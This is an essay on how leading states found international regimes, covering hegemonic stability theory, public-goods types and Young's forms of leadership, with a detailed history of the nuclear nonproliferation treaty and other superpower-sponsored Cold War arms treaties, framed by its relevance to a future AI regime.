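# Great-power leadership in founding international technology regimes, and what it implies for AI

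## What a leading state does for an international regime

An international regime is a set of rules, procedures and bodies that states accept for one subject, whether or not it is based on a treaty. States have built regimes for nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, and internet names and addresses, and governments are now discussing one for artificial intelligence (AI). In several of the earlier cases, one or two very powerful states did most of the drafting, paid much of the cost and pressured the others. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s about whether a regime needs such a state or merely benefits from one.

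International rules may need a leading state because no authority above states can tax, fine or imprison, as a government can within its own country, to make them pay for things that benefit everybody. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), concludes that states must supply shared benefits voluntarily, under agreements that enforce themselves. Many of these benefits, such as an intact ozone layer, are public goods, meaning that one state's enjoyment leaves no less for the others and nobody can exclude a state that has not contributed. Each state does best if it leaves the others to provide the good, which economists call free-riding, but if every state does this, the good is never provided.

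Most academic work on regimes starts from a definition by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, which Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger call the consensus definition in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (1996). It has four parts: principles (beliefs about how the world works and what is right), norms (general rights and duties), rules (specific commands and prohibitions) and procedures for collective decisions. These form a regime when the expectations of the states involved converge on them. Unlike an organisation, a regime cannot hire inspectors or send letters. It is also usually wider than any one treaty. The nuclear nonproliferation regime includes the 1968 treaty, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the export guidelines of the supplier states and several regional treaties. A written text is not enough to make a regime. Levy, Young and Zürn, in *The Study of International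 Regimes* (1995), use the term "dead letter regimes" for written rules on which nobody's expectations converge, and give the many truce agreements of the Bosnian war as an example.

Regime formation is the process by which states arrive at such rules, mostly by bargaining. A great power is a state strong enough that its refusal can change whether a rule works for everyone else. A hegemon is a single state with far more power than any other in a given field. A state may dominate one field and have only ordinary power in another.

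### One stabiliser or a small group

The case for a hegemon began with the Great Depression. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s went so badly because no state was looking after the world economy. Britain had done so before 1914 but no longer could, and the United States was able to but unwilling. In Kirkus Reviews' (1973) summary of the book, Britain turned to the Commonwealth and to managing its own currency, while American leaders put domestic demands first. No country would support glutted markets or lend abroad to counter the downturn. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

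The reasoning rests on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Large groups tend to fail to provide public goods for themselves because each member waits for the rest. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member wants the good enough to provide some of it even if nobody else contributes. Kindleberger's stabiliser is that member. Other scholars then extended the argument from economic crises to rules in general. The result was hegemonic stability theory, the claim that cooperation among states depends on one dominant state that supplies or enforces it. In its simplest version, regimes weaken as power spreads. Hasenclever and colleagues doubt that Kindleberger would have accepted this extension, because he was concerned with what a leading state does by itself and thought regimes an unpromising substitute. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), he also listed the growth of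 economic knowledge alongside American leadership among the possible reasons why the years after 1945 went better than those after 1918.

Hegemonic stability theory allows that states may keep to common rules once the rules exist, but it denies that they will share the burden of making the rules and punishing those who break them. The hegemon is supposed to bear that burden. Eichengreen, in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987), separates a carrot version of the theory, in which the dominant state in effect pays smaller states to stay in, from a stick version, in which it threatens those that leave. Smaller states plainly gain from a hegemon that bears the burden for everyone, but one that shifts it onto weaker states may keep most or all of the benefit.

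The most damaging reply came from the political scientist Duncan Snidal, whose *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) showed that the theory needs two assumptions: that the matter at stake is a public good, and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. Snidal thought that the first holds for relatively few international issues and that the second is probably false. A small group of large states can provide a public good without a hegemon, as long as each considers how the others will react. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even leave everyone better off than they were at the height of its power.

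Suppose, for example, that a regime costs 30 to set up and run. A state that gains 40 from it will pay the full cost and come out 10 ahead, even if every other state free-rides. If there are instead two states that gain 25 each, neither will pay alone, since it would lose 5. But together they gain 50, so if they split the cost at 15 each, both come out 10 ahead. Free-riding offers them little, because a state that withholds its 15 cannot expect the other to pay the full 30. It would lose the regime and its own net gain of 10.

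The argument weakens as the group grows. Ten states that gain 5 each also value the regime at 50 in total, and all would profit if each paid 3. But any seven of them could cover the cost at about 4.3 each and still profit slightly, so each state can hope to be among the three that pay nothing. The political scientist Russell Hardin, on whose work Snidal's argument builds, held that the smallest number of members who would profit by acting together is what matters, not the size of the group. In the three versions of the example, that number is one, two and seven.

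Losing the hegemon creates a bargaining problem even in the two-state case. An equal split is only one of many that would work, since a state that gains 25 still profits if it pays 24 and its partner pays 6. Each state has reason to hold out for the smaller share, so the talks may drag on or fail even when both agree that the regime is worth having. Krasner regarded such disputes over who gets what as the real problem in regime formation, and power as the usual means of settling them. Another answer is an institution within which the large states bargain. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* treats such an arrangement as a condition for a "group hegemon". Several powerful states may have the means and the worldwide interests to manage a crisis together, but they also need a body that shapes their behaviour.

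Keohane points out in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that actors which are large relative to the group have more reason both to provide a collective good and to organise others to provide it. He also argued that regimes can outlast the hegemony that produced them, and case studies have since found regimes that formed without a hegemon. Hegemonic stability theory is best read as describing one of several situations that favour regimes.

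### How many states a regime needs

For many problems, it matters a great deal which states contribute to a regime, although the example so far has assumed that it doesn't. Barrett distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine.

The supply of some goods depends only on the best single effort. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American patients with money from an American charity, and the whole world now uses them. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, adds the example of a missile system to deflect an asteroid. A capable state has reason to provide such a good alone if it gains more than the good costs.

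Other goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Cuts in greenhouse gases are an example, because the atmosphere responds to the total, wherever the cuts are made. A state will usually make some cuts by itself, since the first ones are cheap, but it stops too early because it counts only its own benefit. It does a lot of harm if a very large emitter stays out, but little if a small state does. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro, for example, emit too little to matter.

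Other goods are weakest-link goods, where the state that does least determines the result for all. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case, because a virus that survives in one country can return to every other. Antibiotic resistance works similarly, because careless prescribing in one country can breed strains that spread to others.

Smallpox shows that comparing costs and gains is not enough to explain this last kind. By the estimates Barrett uses, eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, while all the international aid for the campaign came to about $98 million over about ten years. The United States therefore had ample reason to pay for all the aid, but it did not. A World Health Assembly vote obliged states to provide about a third of the aid, Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed. Money alone could not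 have achieved eradication either, because the disease had to disappear from every country at the same time, including very poor ones.

Restraint regimes, which are meant to keep states from doing something, are weakest-link goods. If states agree not to build a certain weapon, one state that builds it defeats the agreement for everyone, even if all the others comply. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is not a restraint regime in this strict sense, because a small producer outside the ban does damage only in proportion to its output.

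This classification goes a step beyond Barrett's own. *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers weakest links and mutual restraint in separate chapters, and his earlier chapter treats mutual restraint as a prisoners' dilemma, in which all gain if all hold back but each would rather be the exception. The two labels are compatible, because "weakest link" describes how contributions combine, while "prisoners' dilemma" describes what each state prefers. Barrett allows that a disease campaign can be both, if the last infected country would not find elimination worthwhile even after all the others had finished. A restraint regime for a powerful technology is likely to be both as well, so it would need every capable state to take part even though each would have a reason to cheat.

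A regime to control a weapon needs the consent of every state that can build it, but not of the states that can't. If only two states can build it, an agreement between them is sufficient, and the other 190 signatures add legitimacy but no protection. If twelve can build it, all twelve must agree, because eleven cannot make up for the missing one by trying harder. Snidal's small group is therefore reassuring only while few states can build the weapon. That number can grow without any change in the treaty if the technology becomes cheaper or easier to copy.

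Enforcement also gets harder as a treaty gains members. Barrett compares a large treaty with one between two neighbours, such as an agreement by the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes. If either country pollutes, the other can credibly threaten to stop cleaning up too, because neither wants to clean up alone. In a treaty with many members, punishing an offender hurts all the countries that have to carry out the punishment, so they may well prefer to let the offence pass.

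### Power, negotiating skill and ideas

The United States had strong reasons to pay for smallpox eradication but left others to pay much of the cost, which suggests that having an interest in an outcome does not by itself make a state lead. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young examined what else is needed and distinguished three forms of leadership in the bargaining that produces a regime.

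Structural leadership means using material power as bargaining leverage, through threats, rewards or access to markets. After the Second World War, the United States wanted its allies to withhold advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The embargo at first depended almost entirely on restricting American exports, so the allies could have kept trading with little risk of undermining it. The American government linked Marshall Plan aid to their cooperation, which gave states that wanted the aid a reason to comply.

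Entrepreneurial leadership is the skill of framing issues, finding compromises and building coalitions. It does not require a strong state. Tommy Koh, a diplomat from Singapore, exercised it in the 1970s United Nations talks on the law of the sea, where he chaired the group seeking a formula for what seabed mining companies should pay.

Intellectual leadership gives negotiators the ideas they use to understand a problem and its solutions. The economic regimes that Western states created after 1945 rested on the idea that trade should be open but that governments must remain able to protect employment at home. That idea owed much to the economics of John Maynard Keynes, one of the negotiators. Delegates who had absorbed it had different options in mind than their predecessors had in 1919.

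Young's leaders are individual people, not states, and the article was partly meant to bring individuals back into the study of international affairs. The labels carry over to states fairly well, though a powerful government may send poor negotiators. Young also claims that an attempt to form a regime succeeds only if at least two of the three forms of leadership are present. This is plausible, because threats can make states negotiate, but somebody still has to find a text that they can all sign, and a clever text won't persuade a state that thinks it has nothing to lose by refusing. The evidence is thin, however. Young and Gail Osherenko tested the claim, along with other hypotheses, on six Arctic cases, and a regime failed to form in only one of them. With so few failures to compare, it is hard to know whether leadership made the difference or whether observers find leaders wherever talks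 have gone well.

Being ahead in a technology is not one of the three forms. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, illustrate this with two athletes. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world, but his competitors were not his followers, whereas Sebastian Coe, also an Olympic champion, went on to run the sport's governing body and reform it. Similarly, a state may sell its technology widely, or see others copy it, without anyone accepting its rules. Fang and Zhang cite China, which has strong 5G and AI products but still faces bans on them in many countries. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China over AI to depend largely on which of them can attract and keep followers.

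### Founding, enforcing and wrecking

The states that founded a regime, those that enforce it, and those that could wreck it can be three different groups. Arguments about whether a regime "needs" a great power often fail to distinguish between them.

Founding a regime requires a state, or a small group of states, that gains enough to take on the work of making the rules, and people who can negotiate them. Power helps, but the two states that gain 25 each can found a regime just as well as the one that gains 40.

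Enforcing a regime's rules requires a state that is willing, as well as able, to punish violations. Eichengreen's study gives a reason to doubt that a hegemon will punish them, even though it is likely to follow the rules itself. He modelled two countries that share a monetary system. Each can devalue its currency to take a larger share of world output, but devaluation causes disorder that harms everyone in both countries. A small country has much to gain from devaluing and bears little of the disorder. A large country has the opposite incentives, so it does not devalue, even to retaliate when the small country cheats, because a second devaluation would hurt it more than it helped. If the two countries are the same size, each would answer the other's devaluation with its own, and because both know this, neither devalues first. The model covers only money and leaves out threats in other fields,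 such as withdrawing aid or military protection.

To wreck a regime, a state needs only to be able to do what the regime forbids or fail to do what it requires. The largest states can wreck a good that depends on the sum of efforts, but even a small, poor state may be able to wreck a weakest-link good, which depends on the least effort any state makes. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests that smallpox may have been eradicated only because Sudan's long civil war paused. Sudan was not a great power and had no hold over other states, but if the fighting had kept vaccinators out, the virus could have survived there and every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

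## The nuclear nonproliferation treaty: two rivals write the rules together

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The United Nations would punish any state that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls, with the veto intact. In December the commission approved the Baruch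 Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

On 24 August 1967, the American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva presented separate but identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is joint sponsorship, in which rival great powers together draft a treaty and present it to other states. The resulting Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Gibbons (2021) counts only five states outside it.

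Joint sponsorship may not fully explain why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed, because the NPT also required far less of the Soviet Union. Under the Baruch Plan, Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreign managers and inspectors to their mines and factories and abandon their bomb project, while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and would never lose their knowledge of how to build them. The NPT did not require either power to give up any weapons. It treats the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and only the other members have to renounce the bomb and accept inspection. Suspected violations go to the Security Council, where both powers kept their veto.

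The main change between the two attempts was who stood to lose. In 1946, any rules would have settled which of the two rivals was ahead. By 1967, both had large arsenals, each new nuclear state was a problem for both, and a treaty could put most of the burden on other countries. The treaty needed those countries' agreement, however, because many of them could have built a bomb by then.

### The German question

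Ireland was the first to ask the United Nations for a nuclear nonproliferation treaty, in the late 1950s. The superpowers took longer, mainly because they disagreed about West Germany.

The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in Europe in 1954, and PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) lists West Germany among the host countries. American forces kept custody of the weapons and only the American president could release them, but in a war allied crews would have delivered some of them. In December 1960 the United States told its NATO allies that it wanted to go further and create a Multilateral Force, which later plans turned into a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews of mixed nationality. Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) explains that American officials hoped the force would give the West Germans enough of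 a voice that they would not want their own bomb. Soviet officials expected the opposite. Their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted in 1963 that the West Germans would first have the force decide by majority instead of unanimously, which would remove the American veto.

The two governments then put forward rival drafts. The American draft of August 1965 banned the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a force under joint control. The Soviet draft, a month later, would have denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. American officials feared that this would outlaw even NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the National Security Council, thought Moscow might drop its objection to those arrangements if Washington gave up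 the Multilateral Force.

That is roughly what happened, but it took another year because the United States first had to find something else to offer the West Germans. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a committee in which allies would take part in nuclear planning without getting any weapons. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a shared fleet. In September 1966 West German Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told President Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

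In the same week Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, met Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, in New York and suggested that they draft the central articles together. Rusk said they could not force other countries to sign, but an agreed text would put them in a much better position to influence those countries. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany, which angered Rusk but did not stop the talks. A small working group spent about a week on the wording. The Soviets gave up their language against "participation" and "access", and against training allied crews or stationing weapons on allied soil. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers to groups of states as well as to single states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force.

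Article I of the final treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. Article II forbids non-nuclear states from receiving or making them. The negotiators had agreed that the treaty would deal only with what it prohibited, and neither article mentions alliances, so joint planning, training and American bombs in Europe stayed legal.

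Soviet officials might later deny this understanding, so the United States wrote down its interpretation as answers to four questions from its allies. In April 1967 William Foster, the chief US negotiator, gave the paper to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. The Soviet delegation made no comment and did not contradict the paper during the rest of the talks. Rusk had argued that silence would be enough, whereas an open contradiction would give opponents in West Germany and Italy a pretext to reject the treaty. The understanding held in public until 2014, when Russia began to accuse NATO of violating Articles I and II. Alberque, who worked on arms control at NATO, wrote to rebut that accusation and so had a stake in reading Soviet silence as consent. But the declassified records support that reading, since Gromyko told Rusk in October 1966 that the draft should not ban consultation among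 allies.

### The blank article

The August 1967 drafts were identical partly because both left Article III blank. That article was to cover safeguards, the inspections and accounting that outsiders use to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian use to bombs.

The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect every non-nuclear member. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries already had inspections by Euratom, the European Communities' nuclear agency, and did not want them replaced. Moscow distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. After a meeting on 26 August, four junior delegates, two from each side, went through the competing texts in private, and on 1 September Roshchin gave Foster a compromise. It let states make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could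 negotiate for its members without being named in the text. It also emphasized nuclear material rather than whole facilities, and allowed about two years for the agreements to take effect.

Roshchin had not shown this text to Moscow. Foster promised only to recommend that Washington try it out on the allies, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967). The episode is a good example of what Young called entrepreneurial leadership. Neither diplomat could impose anything on the other's government, and the solution depended on a few people finding words that both capitals could accept.

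America's allies were slower to accept them. A declassified official history by the U.S. Department of State records that West Germany's ambassador to NATO called the Soviet text discriminatory and doubted that the phrase "other States" could cover Euratom, a supranational body. The Italian ambassador wanted five years instead of two, and feared that IAEA inspectors would arrive automatically if the talks with Euratom failed. The superpowers did not present a complete draft until 18 January 1968.

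By then other governments had changed the treaty as well. The August draft had no article on disarmament and no time limit. Under pressure from Mexico and other nonaligned states, the January draft added Article VI, which commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It also limited the treaty to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A second joint draft, on 11 March, allowed members to call a review conference every five years, which has given non-nuclear states a regular chance to complain about the pace of disarmament. Mexico then won further amendments in the General Assembly that American diplomats had tried to prevent, as the documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show.

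Diplomats often describe the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Historians doubt that the superpowers gave up much. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses research by Dane Swango, who found that the promise of technology was hardly a concession for the United States, because it continued to grant nuclear aid according to its wider interests. The promise of disarmament, in Article VI, has no deadline.

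The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. France, Argentina and Brazil were among those that abstained. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than fifty other states signed on 1 July. The treaty needed ratification by those three governments and forty others to enter into force, which it did on 5 March 1970.

Several governments objected to the treaty despite its joint sponsorship. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb because China and Pakistan were neighbours. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and Italian officials resented what they called second-class status. One refusal could also lead to others, since Pakistan would not sign without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign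 without Brazil.

### Bargains and threats

One explanation for why so many states nevertheless joined is that they would rather go without the bomb than live among neighbours that all had it. Another is that the nuclear powers formed a cartel and imposed the treaty on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model.

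In the model, most states comply willingly, but a few want the bomb whatever others do. If those few succeed, their neighbours lose their reason for holding back, and the bargain can unravel. The superpowers therefore have to coerce the few, for example by threatening to withdraw aid or protection. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so they can sustain it only if the bargain keeps the number of states they must coerce small.

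The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington threatens to abandon an ally that has started work on a bomb, Moscow can offer that country fuel and protection. The threat then fails, and the United States loses an ally to its main rival. If Washington expects this, it will not make the threat. Each superpower can therefore discipline its clients only if it trusts the other not to take them in. Snidal's small group of large states only had to share the burden of a regime, but the superpowers also had to pass up chances to weaken each other's alliances. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

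Coe and Vaynman tested the model on a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found support for the model's predictions. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that they offer abundant evidence of collusion. Both superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and did not try to help or reassure states that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also infer that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. This effect is harder to establish from the superpowers' behavior, because nobody can observe how many states would have built a bomb if the two had done nothing.

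How much coercion a state needs, if any, depends on what it gives up by complying. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models proliferation as a set of local arms races between pairs of rivals. A state gains *z* if only it has the bomb and loses *z* if only its rival has it. Building the bomb costs *c*, which is less than *z*, so a state that arms alone nets *z* − *c*. If both arm, the advantages cancel and each gets −*c*. If neither arms, each gets zero. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without a treaty both arm.

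The superpowers now offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. If its rival has joined and complied, a state gets *a* by doing the same and *z* − *c* − *d* by refusing, so it joins if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

If its rival has refused, the state gets *a* − *z* by joining and −*c* − *d* by refusing, which leads to the same condition. The reward therefore has to rise with the intensity of the rivalry, and can be smaller if the bomb is expensive or the sanction is harsh. (A separate penalty in the model deters states that join and then cheat.)

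Suppose that the bomb costs 2, the sanction is worth 1, and three states have rivalries worth 4, 6 and 20. They need rewards of 1, 3 and 17. A treaty that offered all three the same terms would have to give each of them 17, or 51 in total. Separate deals would require only 21, but each deal takes time and effort to negotiate. If the superpowers gave up on the most reluctant state, they could win over the other two with rewards totaling 4.

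Verdier concludes that the cheapest policy is a mixture, and sorts states by their cost of compliance:

- **Low cost:** The treaty's own terms were enough. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little use for a bomb and ratified quickly. Verdier also puts Sweden here, although it had a weapons programme. Its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but did not wish to, and that much would depend on West Germany.
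- **Intermediate cost:** These states needed a further inducement or a threat. NATO protection removed the need for a Norwegian bomb. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor that was under construction there, promised to keep its troops in the country, and so blocked the sale.
- **High cost:** Neither the treaty nor side deals were sufficient. Brazil and Argentina stayed out for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

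Verdier found a statistical relation between these costs, the inducements and threats that states received, and their decisions to join. However, the model treats the nuclear powers as a single player and does not explain how they came to act as one. Coe and Vaynman's theory addresses that question.

### Why the superpowers changed their minds

Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons, according to Coe and Vaynman. They attribute the change to experience, which taught both superpowers that allies with nuclear weapons were harder to control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and then withdrew from NATO's military command, and China tested one in 1964 while it was quarrelling with Moscow.

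Nuti doubts that French and Chinese behaviour was the main cause. In his account, the Soviet Union was gradually catching up with the United States in nuclear strength, and each became able to devastate the other. Sharing weapons with allies had made sense while the United States was safe from attack, but it became dangerous once a war that began in Europe could reach American cities. After the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 made this clear, both governments wanted above all to stabilise Europe, where Germany was the most dangerous place. Nuti regards nonproliferation as partly a by-product of this wider European settlement.

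The Soviet evidence favours Nuti's explanation. Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies in October 1963, a year before the Chinese test, that he would tolerate NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty constrained West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, whom Nuti quotes from research by Balazs Szalontai, said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The American evidence is less clear. The United States still had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union in 1966, so vulnerability explains the timing better than parity does. American officials also worried about a wider range of countries, including India, Israel and Japan.

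If Nuti is right about Soviet motives, Moscow had little reason to police the treaty for its own sake after West Germany signed it in 1969. When India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet government did not criticise the test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The superpowers seem to have colluded most closely where a new nuclear state would have threatened them both. Coe and Vaynman's model probably explains how the superpowers enforced the rules better than it explains why they wrote them.

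### Limiting the suppliers

The Indian test exposed a different weakness. India had relied on imported technology, and the treaty could not stop all such trade. Gheorghe, a political scientist who studies the nuclear market, argues that suppliers tend to compete to sell technology and materials that make it easier to build a bomb. This free market emerged in the 1950s, and by the 1970s it looked like an especially dangerous way for more states to get the bomb. One seller's restraint does little in such a market, because the buyer can go to another. The Soviet Union had strictly limited its nuclear exports since 1958, as *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* notes, but that did not prevent sales by Western firms.

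In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for nuclear exports. France was not a member of the NPT, but it was a major exporter that could have undercut the rest, so Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, worked to bring it in. Getting the exporters to agree meant that the rules went no further than the least willing of them would accept.

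Until 1977 the two superpowers had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, which let them go further than the treaty on their own. The treaty let states outside it buy nuclear goods under safeguards that covered only the plant involved. The superpowers began to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, which, in Verdier's view, removed any advantage in staying outside the treaty. But this leverage had limits. The Carter administration could not persuade West Germany, an ally, to cancel a 1975 agreement to sell nuclear technology to Brazil.

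### Results and exceptions

In February 1963 McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that there might be as many as 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. American intelligence reports in the mid-1960s listed up to 15 countries with reasons to want the bomb. By the National Security Archive's count, only five countries beyond the original nuclear powers have built it since: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, leaving nine nuclear-armed states. North Korea is the only one of the five that built nuclear weapons after joining the treaty.

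The gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy's figure was a warning about a world without controls, and a state with a reason to want a bomb may still decide not to build one. Maerli and Lodgaard, two Norwegian analysts cited by the National Security Archive, think there would be many more nuclear states without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits the regime with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more. American pressure on individual countries also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among those that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their programmes.

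The United States was less strict with some friends. It tried to stop Israel from building a bomb, failed, and then settled for an understanding between President Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, that Israel would neither test its weapons nor declare them. It also opposed Pakistan's programme until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected but would "set that aside for the time being".

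Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose research the same review forum discusses, regard such deals as a form of nonproliferation policy, because a secret arsenal puts less pressure on neighbours to seek their own than an open one does. Nuti replies that the United States set nonproliferation aside whenever it conflicted with a more urgent strategic interest. Both can be true, since an American government that had decided not to punish an ally still had reason to keep the ally's bomb secret. Neither case matches the central danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which one superpower shelters a state that the other is trying to punish. In both cases, the United States was dealing with its own partners and was unwilling to carry through a punishment, so Moscow did not need to undercut one.

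Such exceptions continued after the Cold War. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

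## Other Cold War treaties the superpowers sponsored together

The NPT came out of a committee that the two superpowers ran together. In 1961 they agreed between themselves to create the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, with five NATO members, five members of the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet alliance) and eight nonaligned countries. The UN General Assembly endorsed it afterwards. Nobody invited China, and France never took its seat because President de Gaulle thought the committee was a propaganda exercise. The committee later changed its name and grew to 31 members, but the American and Soviet delegates remained its co-chairmen until 1978.

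A declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes how the committee worked in the 1960s. Members took daily turns in the chair. Attempts to set up working groups failed, so the work took place in plenary sessions, a few informal meetings and private meetings between the two co-chairmen. Any delegation could raise any subject, though the committee mostly discussed what interested the co-chairmen or what the General Assembly had asked for.

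The treaty on seabed weapons followed the usual sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward rival drafts in 1969 and then bargained in private. That September the United States sent its latest text to its allies and asked for a "green light" to settle a joint draft with the Soviet co-chairman, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969). After other countries asked for changes, Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman, handed his American colleague a revised text on 13 April 1970. In *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970), the U.S. Department of State gave NATO until 22 April to agree, so that the co-chairmen could present the text the next day. Both delegations later recruited other countries to co-sponsor the General Assembly resolution that commended the treaty.

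Other states could change a joint draft, but mostly in minor ways. In 1967 the co-chairmen reviewed changes to the NPT proposed by a dozen governments and refused to alter its two central articles. Mexico got its article on disarmament, but without the specific steps it had wanted, such as an end to all nuclear tests and to the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

American officials worried about losing this arrangement. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, the agency's director, Gerard Smith (1969), warned that unless the Geneva committee produced a success, the "impatient and excluded majority" in the United Nations might challenge its small membership and the superpowers' control over it.

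### Five treaties and their price

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished it in Moscow after talks in the Geneva committee had stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted seven inspections a year on each side's territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and agreed to a ban limited to the three environments where neither side needed inspectors.

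This treaty did forbid nuclear tests of a kind that both powers had been conducting, though they could continue testing underground. The United States also gave up peaceful nuclear explosions that would spread radioactive debris beyond its borders, because the Soviet Union blocked an exception for them, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

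The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 required smaller concessions. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, which the United States had no plans to do. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military activity in space and to link the matter to the removal of American bases abroad. It dropped both demands in 1963, and the General Assembly then called on all states to keep such weapons out of space. The treaty made that appeal binding and also banned military bases on the Moon. It did not restrict things both powers relied on, such as spy satellites and missiles that cross space on the way to their targets. The two powers again began with rival drafts, but negotiated in the UN committee on outer space instead of the disarmament committee.

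The first Soviet draft of the seabed treaty would have banned every military use of the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The American draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, starting 3 miles out. The United States tracked submarines with surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor and considered them essential to its defence (Federation of American Scientists, *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*). In August 1969 the Soviet Union accepted the narrower ban, which in Smith's view meant giving up a strong propaganda advantage. The United States accepted the 12-mile limit.

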